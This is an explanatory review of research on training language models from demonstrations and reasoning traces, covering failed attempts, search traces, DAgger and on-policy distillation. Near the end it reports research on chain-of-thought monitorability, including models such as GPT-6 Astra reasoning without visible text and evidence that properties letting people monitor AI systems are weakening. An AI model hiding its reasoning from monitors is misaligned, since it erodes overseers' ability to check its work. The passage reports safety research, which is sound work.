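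The training settings may also have favoured QwQ. Du and colleagues tried several learning rates, which control the size of each parameter update, on the QwQ traces and used the best one throughout. The QwQ traces gave only 6.5% with a rate ten times higher and 8.5% with one ten times lower. The human texts might have done better with a rate tuned for them, though the gap was large.

They also had a model that doesn't use long reasoning add checks and corrected mistakes to its own solutions. Training on almost 5,000 of these edited solutions gave 11% to 12%, no better than the unedited ones. Adding a mistake to a finished solution doesn't turn it into a search, which agrees with what Xiang and colleagues saw when they prompted for backtracking.

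None of this shows that failed attempts made the QwQ traces so useful. Du and colleagues removed the phrases that often signal a change of direction, but left the changes themselves in place.

### Students that did better without failed steps

In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether learners benefit from seeing failed attempts. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written for mathematics problems and had a judge model diagram the steps in each, marking those that belonged to abandoned approaches. They trained three student models on 10,000 traces that contained failed steps and, separately, on 10,000 that didn't. The students trained on traces without failed steps generally scored higher on mathematics and general science questions, and wrote shorter answers.

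There are good reasons to expect failed attempts in demonstrations to harm the student's learning. Fine-tuning trains the student on every token, so it practises making the mistake as well as correcting it. An abandoned attempt also stays in the text, where it can influence later steps. But problems that provoke failed steps are probably harder, so the traces with failed steps and those without may also have differed in difficulty.

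Luo and colleagues then trained a model to rewrite traces that contain failed steps. Its instructions were to keep the core reasoning and any useful checks, fill in logical leaps, and cut the dead ends. For each trace it wrote eight versions, and reinforcement learning favoured those with the highest reward:

R = L × C × (0.75 × A₁ + 0.25 × A₂)

C is 1 if the judge finds no failed steps and 0 otherwise. L is 0 if the text shows that it is a rewrite, for instance by mentioning "the original reasoning process", and 1 otherwise. A₁ and A₂ measure how well the text suits the student. They use KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The researchers convert the divergences into scores between 0 and 1, where a smaller divergence gets a higher score.

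A₁ compares the rewriter's probabilities for each next token with the student's. The rewriter has seen the original trace, while the student has seen only the question and the rewritten text so far. If the two agree, the student could have predicted the text without the original. A₂ checks that the rewritten reasoning leads the student towards the same answer as the original did. The researchers call A₁ and A₂ together the distribution alignment reward, and C the logical coherence reward.

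They rewrote the 8,819 traces that contained failed steps, out of a training set of 30,000, and left the rest unchanged. The table gives each student's average accuracy across six mathematics tests and two general ones.

| Student and tests | Before training (%) | Original traces (%) | Failed-step traces rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, mathematics | 10.4 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 23.6 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
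| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 48.7 | 51.8 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general | 28.5 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general | 54.6 | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general | 70.0 | 56.3 | 71.1 |

The gain of about 2.4 points in mathematics is consistent across students and, for Qwen, across three training runs. But removing failed steps seems to account for less than half of it. Qwen gained only 0.9 points when Luo and colleagues replaced the traces that had failed steps with other DeepSeek-R1 traces that had none, and it lost 0.9 when they dropped the traces with failed steps without replacing them. Scores for the original traces had a standard deviation of 0.6 between training runs, so either change could be due to chance.

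The gain of nearly 15 points on general tests mostly recovers an earlier loss, since training on the original traces had lowered Qwen's score by almost 14. Replacing the failed-step traces with the untrained Qwen model's own correct solutions restored the general score to 70.5%, nearly as high as rewriting did, while replacing them with clean DeepSeek-R1 traces raised it only to 57.6%. Familiar style therefore looks more important here than the absence of failed steps. Still, when the researchers removed C from the reward, the general score fell by 4.8 points, more than when they removed any other part.

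A rewritten solution can also include a search. One example factors 3y² − y − 24 as (3y + a)(y + b), which requires ab = −24 and 3b + a = −1. The rewritten solution tries pairs (a, b) whose product is −24. The pair (1, −24) gives 3b + a = −71, (2, −12) gives −34, and the next three give −21, −14 and −6, before (8, −3) gives −1. Five of the six attempts fail, but the attempts follow an order, and the student can see from each line why that pair is wrong. The solution then states, correctly, that no other pair works, although it hasn't tried them all.

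### A search that models could not copy

Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, describes a task on which written-out search failed almost completely. It came from a public competition to fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-3-Nano, on nine kinds of puzzle. In the cryptarithm puzzles, each digit has a secret symbol, and each operator symbol stands for an unknown operation, such as addition or multiplication. In some, the numbers are also written backwards. The solver sees a few coded equations and must complete another.

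In a made-up example, the line "km ? mp = pr" could mean 12 + 23 = 35, but also 13 + 34 = 47 or 91 − 17 = 74. Nothing in the line shows which reading is right, so the solver has to guess part of the code, check whether the other equations still work, and go back if they don't.

Patel wrote a program that searches this way and answers 71% of the puzzles correctly. In about a quarter of the puzzles, the examples don't determine the code. Patel turned the program's reasoning into written traces and fine-tuned the model on them, using eleven different designs. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 7%. The same method brought the model to at least 99% accuracy on four easier tasks, such as writing Roman numerals and converting units, so the training procedure itself worked.

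Patel checked 7,566 lines in 100 of the model's traces. On the lines that eliminate candidates, 97% to 100% of the arithmetic was right, but the verdicts on whether a candidate survives followed from the numbers only 16% to 57% of the time. In one trace, the model had to find a product ending in 4. It wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, continued through 7, 8 and 9, stated that none matched, and then dropped the correct operation.

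According to Patel, the model learned the verdict as a stock phrase. During training, it always predicted the verdict from the program's earlier lines. The program's verdict was always correct, and the loss fell almost to zero. When the model continued from its own lines, it wrote the phrase whether or not the numbers supported it. Most candidates in a long search fail, so "none matches" is also a good guess for a model that hasn't learned to compare the numbers.

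Accuracy was equally low across designs, though the share of answers that hit the 7,680-token limit ranged from 1% to 87%, so running out of space doesn't explain the failure. Traces that spelled out the backtracking often repeated the same attempts because the model lost track of what it had tried. Patel also trained three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, on the same traces, and none got more than 4% right.

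To test whether the search was to blame, Patel gave the model some or all of the code for the digits and trained it again. With no code it solved 3% of the puzzles, with half the code 2 out of 42 (5%), and with the full code 24 out of 42 (57%). The full code also makes the puzzle easier in other ways, such as shortening the trace, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the search. The result for half the code is more informative because it shows that even a small search can make the model fail. If a puzzle uses all ten digits, knowing five of them cuts the possible codes from 3,628,800 to 120, yet accuracy hardly changed.

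Patel concludes that a model can't learn a search from its written trace when no chain of forward steps leads to the answer. A version of the program that never guesses, writing a digit only when the equations force it, solved 1 of 659 puzzles. Patel's conclusion is too broad if it means that models can't copy search at all, because Gandhi's much smaller model did so on Countdown. That model also had to guess, but it could check every finished attempt by comparing one number with the target.

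### Two ways around the problem

Patel had more success with another task in the competition that called for search, although hand-written traces got the model to only about 5%. In this puzzle, the model is given several strings of eight bits before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and has to apply the rule to a new string. The copying and logic in Patel's traces were flawless, but the traces gave the rule without showing how to find it, because the writer "already knows the answer and cannot un-know it while writing". Du and colleagues suspected something similar of their contest solvers.

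Patel then had a model that scored 52.6% attempt the puzzles itself, and fine-tuned on the traces that led to right answers. Two rounds of this self-training raised accuracy to 67.8%, with most of the gain in the first round. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 18.6% to 0.2%. The model can repeat a search it has just carried out, and the trace is also in its own style, which may matter as much. Some of the hand-written traces opened with words that the model doesn't normally use at the start of an answer. When Patel supplied the earlier lines of such a trace, the model predicted what came next with 92% to 95% accuracy, but it never began an answer that way on its own.

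The competition's winning team did most of the search for the cryptarithms in advance. It classified equations by their pattern of repeated symbols, so "km ? mp = pr" becomes ABBCCD. For each of 4,205 patterns, a program listed all the operations and digits that fit, and the model memorised the lists. Given a puzzle, the model recalls the candidates for the equation with the fewest and checks them against the other equations. The team scored 0.92 overall, compared with 0.85 for Patel, who attributes nearly all of the difference to the cryptarithms and the bit puzzles.

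Patel describes this as replacing search with memory and checking. But the model still searches a short list, trying candidates and rejecting them on the page. The approach works because these puzzles have few enough patterns to catalogue, which isn't true of olympiad problems.

### Which searches a student can use

Du and Luo made different comparisons, so their apparently conflicting results may be compatible. Du and colleagues compared searches written by people with searches written by a model. Luo and colleagues compared a model's traces with and without failed steps, and even the traces without failed steps can include weighing options and checking results. Neither compared a full search with a bare solution to the same problem. Gandhi and Qin did, and found that whether training on the search worked better depended on the game and on whether the solution-only model got extra attempts.

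The size of the student explains part of the pattern. Luo's students had 1 to 7 billion parameters, while the student that gained so much from QwQ's traces had 32 billion. When Du and colleagues gave the same traces to students with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the smaller one scored below a 72-billion-parameter model without long reasoning, and the larger one scored only slightly above it. That comparison is demanding for models of their size, and both may still have improved on their own earlier scores. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qin's models had fewer than 40 million parameters and still learned to search Sudoku grids. However, they trained only on Sudoku, so they didn't need capacity for other skills.

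It seems to matter more whether a reader could work out each next move from what is already on the page. In a Countdown search, the choice of numbers to combine is openly a guess, and a single comparison shows whether it worked. A reader can follow the list of factor pairs in Luo's example in the same way. In the olympiad proof, however, nothing before the halving line suggests drawing one, and in Patel's hand-written bit traces, nothing leads up to the rule. Luo's A₁ reward comes close to measuring whether a reader could work out the moves, because it is high when the student could have predicted the text without seeing the original trace.

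But Patel's study shows that this isn't enough. In some of the eleven designs, each verdict restated the numbers that justified it, and the model still failed. A cryptarithm can have up to 50 billion combinations of digits and operations, far too many to write out in 7,680 tokens, so any trace has to leave out most of them. The student also has to keep track of which branches it has closed. *Project Aletheia* (2026) tries to make this easier in logic puzzles by having the teacher write down the current assignment, the result of each check and a marker at every conflict before it backtracks.

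A failed attempt is more useful in a demonstration when the expert explains why she abandoned it. For example, she might note that expanding the bracket left her with more terms to collect. If she writes only "But wait, let's try another way", the student learns to write that sentence without seeing why she went back. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) applies a similar idea to a teacher model that gets stuck. A tutor with access to a reference solution cuts the trace back to the last step it could verify and inserts a hint, and the teacher continues from there. The student sees where the approach changed without having to imitate everything the teacher wrote after it went wrong.

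## The view that learners must practise on their own attempts

A demonstration that includes failed attempts still shows only the expert's failures. The expert who solved 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18 tried expanding the bracket, but she never wrote 2(x + 3) = 13, so a student who has written that line can't learn from her solution how to notice the slip or what to do next. People who hold a fourth view argue that no demonstration, however full, can cover this, because the expert doesn't make the learner's mistakes. They say the learner has to attempt problems, and a teacher or a checking program has to respond to those attempts.

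### Students who explained the steps to themselves

Some human students do part of this work while reading. Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989), in *Self-Explanations*, followed eight people with no college physics as they learned mechanics from a textbook over several weeks. Each had to answer questions on the chapter correctly before studying three worked examples. As they studied the examples, they explained aloud what they understood after each line. They then solved 19 problems, and the researchers compared the four who did best with the other four.

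| Average per student | Best four | Other four |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the problems | 82% | 46% |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
| Explanations of the physics, per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Remarks about not understanding, per example | 9.3 | 1.1 |

The examples left out reasons, much as the expert's algebra did. In one, a block hangs from three strings that meet at a knot, and the solution treats the knot as "the body" without explaining that the forces there add up to zero. Three of the four best students said they didn't understand this line, and none of the other students said so.

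The best students started with no better grasp of the theory than the others. Before the examples, both groups could state an average of 5.5 of the 12 parts into which the researchers divided Newton's laws. While explaining the examples, the best students added an average of three more parts, and the others added 0.25.

The study had only eight students and grouped them by their results, so it can't show that explaining caused the learning. The explanations might also have helped because of their content, regardless of who produced them, in which case a teacher could write them into the demonstration. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* tested this, and its preliminary results suggest that explanations from a teacher worked less well than the ones students produced themselves.

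### How small mistakes grow

A student who explains an expert's solution is still following the expert's steps. The mathematical argument for practice is about what happens once the learner departs from those steps.

Take a learner that imitates an expert over T steps, each of which can cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert gets into, the learner chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give this limit on the learner's total cost J, where J* is the expert's:

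J ≤ J* + eT²

The square arises because one mistake may put the learner in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it may go on to get everything wrong. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 10. For instance, the learner might have a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and, if it gets that step right, no chance of one later. If a first-step mistake ruins all 100 steps, the average extra cost is 10% of 100. If the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, the worst case is about 5.

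Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, in which the expert labels the learner's own situations:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert say what she would do in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the training data, retrain the learner, and return to step 2.

For a learner with error rate e in the situations it reaches itself, the limit becomes

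J ≤ J* + ueT

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the same figures give an extra cost of 0.1 instead of 10. DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant that doesn't grow with T, and it requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

This hundredfold improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If she can do so within a few steps, u stays small, but if one mistake can spoil everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the limit returns to 10. It may also be harder to keep e at 0.001 in the situations the learner reaches, which are likely to be messier than the expert's.

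The improvement largely disappears when only the final answer counts, as in most mathematics tests. A failed solution then has a loss of 1, however many of its lines are wrong. The expected loss from plain imitation is therefore already at most eT, or 0.1, which is consistent with the bound that Wies and colleagues proved. Labelling the learner's own situations improves on this limit only if u is below 1. If an expert could still reach the right answer nine times out of ten after any slip, u would be 0.1 and the limit would fall to 0.01. For a language model solving equations, the theory supports practice mainly as a way to learn how to recover from mistakes.

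### Experts who know too much

An expert's advice may not help, even in the learner's own situations, if it relies on information the learner doesn't have. Suppose a prize is behind one of two closed doors, and anyone can look through a window to check which one before choosing. An expert who already knows the right door walks straight through it, so over many demonstrations she uses each door about half the time and never looks through the window. A learner that imitates her perfectly will pick a door at random and never learn to check.

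Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. When several situations look the same to the learner, a perfect imitator takes each action with the expert's probability of taking it, averaged over those situations. In one of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the learner can see only a short distance. It ought to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. But if it imitates an expert who knows where the goal is, it steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. Labelling the learner's own positions wouldn't fix this, because the expert would still label them only "left" or "right".

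*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a further problem, using an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. In the demonstrations, the expert always opens the box with the prize. A model that has learned to predict these sequences picks a box at random but treats the choice as if the expert had made it, so it predicts the prize with certainty when the correct probability is still one half. The proposed remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which give no evidence about where the prize is, so that the model learns only from what happens next. Learners may have picked up a similar false confidence from Patel's hand-written bit traces, whose writer already knew the rule.

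Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found a similar effect in mathematics. They had a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solve 100 hard problems with and without a correct solution in view. The model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per answer when unaided, but only about 9 times with the full solution in view.

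They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 54.8% before fine-tuning, 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and 20.2% after training on the aided ones. The model wrote both sets and every answer was right, so neither an unfamiliar author nor wrong answers can explain the difference. The aided answers were only about a sixth as long, however, so the model may also have learned to stop too early.

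### Three ways for a model to practise

Self-training is the simplest form of practice for a language model:

1. The student writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program keeps those with the right final answer.
3. Fine-tuning trains the student on them, and the process can start again.

These solutions use only information that the student had, and two rounds of training on such solutions worked on Patel's bit puzzles, where hand-written traces had failed. The filter matters because it supplies the new information. When Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, fine-tuned a model on the model's own unfiltered answers, it became worse at following instructions. The company's October 2025 report, *On-Policy Distillation*, suggests that this happened because any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so each update moves the model a little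 further from where it began.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which was used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also learns from wrong attempts, but it gives each whole attempt a single mark. A student that writes 2(x + 3) = 13 and answers x = 3.5 learns that the attempt failed, but not which line was wrong.

On-policy distillation gives a separate mark to every token. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the student as it currently is. The method has four steps:

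1. The student writes an attempt.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability that it would have given to each token in it.
3. Each token gets an advantage, A = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, and the student writes new attempts.

Suppose that after "2(x + 3) =" the student gives "13" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01. The advantage for "13" is log(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1. The next line, x + 3 = 6.5, follows correctly from the mistake. If the student gives that line a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.95, its advantage is about +0.05, so nearly all the penalty falls on the mistake.

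Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a small student model treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher model penalises the phrases that lead to the mistake, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it. The penalty, averaged over the tokens the student might write, equals the reverse KL divergence, which Li and colleagues used to train students on fixed solutions.

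### Accuracy and cost

Thinking Machines Lab built on results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which took a model trained on a teacher's solutions and continued its training in two ways. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | 2024 AIME (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's solutions only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
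| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better on both tests with a tenth of the computation. In its own experiment, the company first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 solutions from a stronger model, which brought it to a score of 60% on the AIME. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts then raised the score to 70%.

The company estimates that ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million solutions to reach the same score. That would take 9 times as much computation if the teacher's solutions already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. The company got these ratios by extending a trend line, since it didn't run the longer training. The ratios also appear to leave out the first 400,000 solutions, which both methods need. With those included, ordinary fine-tuning would still take three to five times as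 much computation.

In another test, the company trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach the original one. The student matched its teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Distillation can be this fast because the teacher has already found a strategy that works, but finding that strategy still required reinforcement learning.

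### Whether the attempts must be the student's own

These comparisons change two things at once. On-policy distillation trains on the student's text instead of the teacher's, and it also uses the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) points out that ordinary fine-tuning uses one sampled token in place of those probabilities.

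In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) isolated the effect of who wrote the training text by always using the teacher's full probabilities. With 1-billion-parameter Llama students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, the best average accuracy was 72% after training on the students' own attempts and 73% after training on the teachers' solutions.

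How the probabilities were compared made more difference. Students trained with forward KL, which gives most weight to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, scored between 71% and 73% in every condition. Those trained with reverse KL, which gives most weight to tokens to which the student assigns high probability, scored between 35% and 72%, depending largely on the learning rate. Practising on their own attempts did help the students with harder versions of the Countdown game, but that advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

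*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a student needs to keep making new attempts during training. It cites DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among recent models whose developers use on-policy distillation. The researchers collected one set of attempts from the student before training and reused it throughout, so the teacher had to read each attempt only once, and training ran up to 11.4 times faster. The fixed attempts gave better results than new ones for 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems for three of the pairs.

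| Student | Before training (%) | New attempts (%) | Fixed first attempts (%) | Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| Nemotron, 30 billion | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

The table overstates the advantage of new attempts for the two Qwen students, because new attempts could be about 16,000 tokens long and fixed ones only about 4,000. When both were limited to 4,000 tokens, the fixed attempts were ahead by 9.5 and 4.2 points at the end of training.

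Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a student's attempts can grow longer during training and drift into text that the teacher would never write, which makes the teacher's scores less reliable. DAgger's guarantee requires an expert who can recover from whatever the learner does, which a language model may not be able to do. Consistent with this explanation, fixed attempts helped most when the student's 64 most likely next tokens overlapped least with the teacher's.

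The student's own mistakes still seem to matter. Zhao and colleagues compared training on the student's first attempts with training on text the teacher had written, using the same scoring for both. The student's attempts worked better on the two pairs where they made this comparison. A teacher may need to see the student's mistakes, but not necessarily new ones after every update.

### Where practice breaks down

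A student that never succeeds learns nothing from a check on its final answers. If it gets a problem right once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including a success. In all the other groups, every attempt has the same reward, so every advantage is zero, and self-training has no correct attempts to keep. Luo and colleagues note that limited capacity can make it hard for small models to learn advanced reasoning by reinforcement learning alone.

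On-policy distillation can still score a failed attempt, but it can raise the probability only of tokens that the student sometimes writes. If the student never writes 2(x + 3) = 14, the teacher can only keep lowering the probability of the alternatives. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation*, that token scores after an error give scattered corrections along the student's wrong path but never a complete repair. In the example above, the teacher scores x + 3 = 6.5 well as the next line, so the student gets no example of going back to change the 13. The paper's method adds supervision for whole steps, and the researchers report that it does substantially better than fine-tuning or ordinary on-policy distillation.

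Practice can also reward bad reasoning. A student might write 2(x + 3) = 16, then x + 3 = 8, and then x = 4. The 16 is wrong and so is the final subtraction, but the errors cancel and the answer is correct. Self-training would keep this solution, and reinforcement learning would reward every line as much as a correct proof. On-policy distillation is less prone to this, because a good teacher would give the 16 a low probability.

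However, the scores require the teacher's probabilities, which rules out most commercial teachers. Luo and colleagues point out that methods of this kind also assume that teacher and student divide text into the same tokens. *CompassOPD* and other recent work try to make on-policy distillation possible between different families of models.

Researchers without a stronger teacher sometimes use a second copy of the student as the teacher and show it the correct solution. The copy then scores each token knowing how the problem ends, which the student doesn't know. When Kim, Luo and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model this way, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. The drop was smaller when the copy saw less of the solution. The same method worked well in chemistry, which Kim, Luo and colleagues attribute to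 a narrower range of problems, where a student has less need to express doubt and change course. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), training with the full solution improved performance in two settings and worsened it in one.

### When demonstrations should come first

Demonstrations are most clearly needed when the student rarely produces anything worth reinforcing. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned its base model on a teacher's solutions before on-policy distillation because fine-tuning can make new kinds of text likely, whereas practice mostly reinforces some of what the student already does. Zhao and colleagues saw this limit when they used a fixed set of attempts from a base model. The attempts were too weak, and using them worked less well than generating new ones.

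Facts also have to come from outside. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of its own company documents and ordinary chat. The model could not have learned what was in the documents through practice alone. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as teacher, then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the company score to 41%.

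A student that can already make reasonable attempts may do better without the first stage. Zhao and colleagues added a round of fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions for two students that already had instruction training. Both ended up less accurate than when they skipped that round and trained on their own scored attempts from the start. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, on-policy distillation also requires that the teacher and student have compatible patterns of thinking, and that the teacher can do something the student hasn't already met in training.

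If the expert has information the learner lacks, starting with demonstrations can make practice much harder. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, there are four doors. The first gives 1 point but opens only with a code, which the learner has to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and the others each take away 2. The expert knows which door gives 2 points and always opens it. An imitator doesn't know, so it picks among those three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average, when it could gain 1 by learning the code. It has also learned never to try the first door, so it is less likely than an untrained learner to discover the code by practising.

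## Do stronger models leave out more than weaker ones?

The expert who always opened the right door knew something her imitator didn't. A stronger language model usually gets the same question as its student, but it may work through more steps without writing them down, as people may once practice has merged their rules. The comparison with human experts depends on whether this happens. If stronger models leave out more steps than weaker ones, their demonstrations will have more gaps as models improve. If they don't, the gaps have some other cause, such as how a developer trained the model.

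### Why a stronger model might write less

Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model writes down intermediate results because it can do only so much computation in one pass through its layers, a limit researchers call its "depth". A model that can do more in one pass needs to write down fewer intermediate results.

Reinforcement learning on final answers does little to preserve a line that a model can do without. Suppose a weak model solves equations like 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18 in 90% of attempts when it writes 2(x + 3) = 14 first, and in 40% when it doesn't. Attempts with the line earn more reward on average, so training makes the line more likely. If a stronger model succeeds 99% of the time with the line and 98% without it, training barely favours the line. The stronger model may still keep writing it, since the reward doesn't penalise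 it. But a length penalty equivalent to more than one percentage point of success would favour dropping the line. For the weak model, the penalty would have to be 50 times as large.

Models can now do much more without writing than they could recently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

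Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied where models at OpenAI get the ability to reason without writing. They found that this ability is stronger when the base model, which pretraining produces, has lower perplexity and so predicts text better. Some architecture changes also help. The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes its text through the same layers more than once, so more operations can build on one another before it writes the next token.

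Wang, Low and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though they call both their measures imperfect. In AISI's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

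Most of this evidence is about what models can leave out, which may differ from what they do leave out when they are free to write out their reasoning. An expert who can solve an equation in her head may still write every line for a class. There is less evidence about what models usually leave out, although Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think Astra reasons less in visible text.

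### Why the traces are long anyway

Reasoning models write far more than earlier models did, as the growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces showed. Much of that text also seems to help the models answer correctly, judging by how far accuracy fell when He and colleagues erased open models' traces.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. If stronger models write longer traces, a reader might therefore learn more from those traces than from a weaker model's short solution.

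But a long trace can still skip a step. A model might check that 4 + 3 = 7 five times and never write down the 14. We can only find out whether a trace contains what a weaker reader needs by giving it to such a reader.

### What weak readers can do with a strong model's trace

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, did this with 12 open models. Each model attempted 5,000 problems from the MATH competition set, 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. These 7,033 problems gave 84,396 traces across the 12 models. The readers were two small models without special training in reasoning, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion).

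The test resembles prefix recovery, but it compares solution-writing models rather than individual solutions. It uses correct traces for problems that all the reasoning models solved. The reader gets the first three sentences of a trace, then the first six, and so on to the end, with up to 1,024 tokens to finish the problem each time.

Roytburg and colleagues express each point as a percentage of the trace, in bins of 2%, and calculate two scores. First-order transfer utility is the reader's average accuracy across all N bins:

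FOTU = (1/N) Σ μ(x)

where μ(x) is the reader's accuracy after seeing x% of the trace. With only four bins, a reader that is right 20%, 40%, 60% and 100% of the time would give a FOTU of 55%.

A trace that announced "x = 4" in its first line would get a FOTU of nearly 100% without showing any reasoning. Second-order transfer utility guards against this by measuring how evenly the help is spread:

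SOTU = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log N

Here h(x) is the share of traces on which the reader first succeeds at point x, excluding traces on which it never succeeds. SOTU is 100% if first successes are spread equally over all the points and 0% if they all come at the same point. Both scores are averaged over the two readers.

The table gives each model's average accuracy and its ranks on three measures. For length, rank 1 means the shortest traces.

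| Model | Accuracy (%) | FOTU rank | SOTU rank | Length rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
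| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and its FOTU, so more accurate models tended to be less useful to weak readers. The correlation was −0.37 after they controlled for length.

The FOTU ranking looks reliable. The two readers ranked the models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90), and a somewhat stronger reader gave a similar ranking. Models that state the answer early and then keep checking it could have had an unfair advantage, so the researchers also recalculated FOTU using only the text before the right answer first appeared. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the old ones.

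The link with accuracy is much less certain. The published 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.42 to −0.36, which is far too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of models. With 12 models, a correlation of −0.39 is compatible with true values from about −0.8 to +0.2. The ranks in the table give a correlation of only −0.17, so the published figure probably comes from more detailed data. Without the two GPT-OSS models, both from OpenAI, the rank correlation is +0.27.

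Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are the most important exceptions. They rank third and fourth in accuracy, and first and third in usefulness. They are also the only two models too large for the researchers to run on their own eight processors. According to the paper's abstract, the highest-performing models rank lowest in transfer utility, which is nearly true of GPT-OSS-120B but clearly not of these two.

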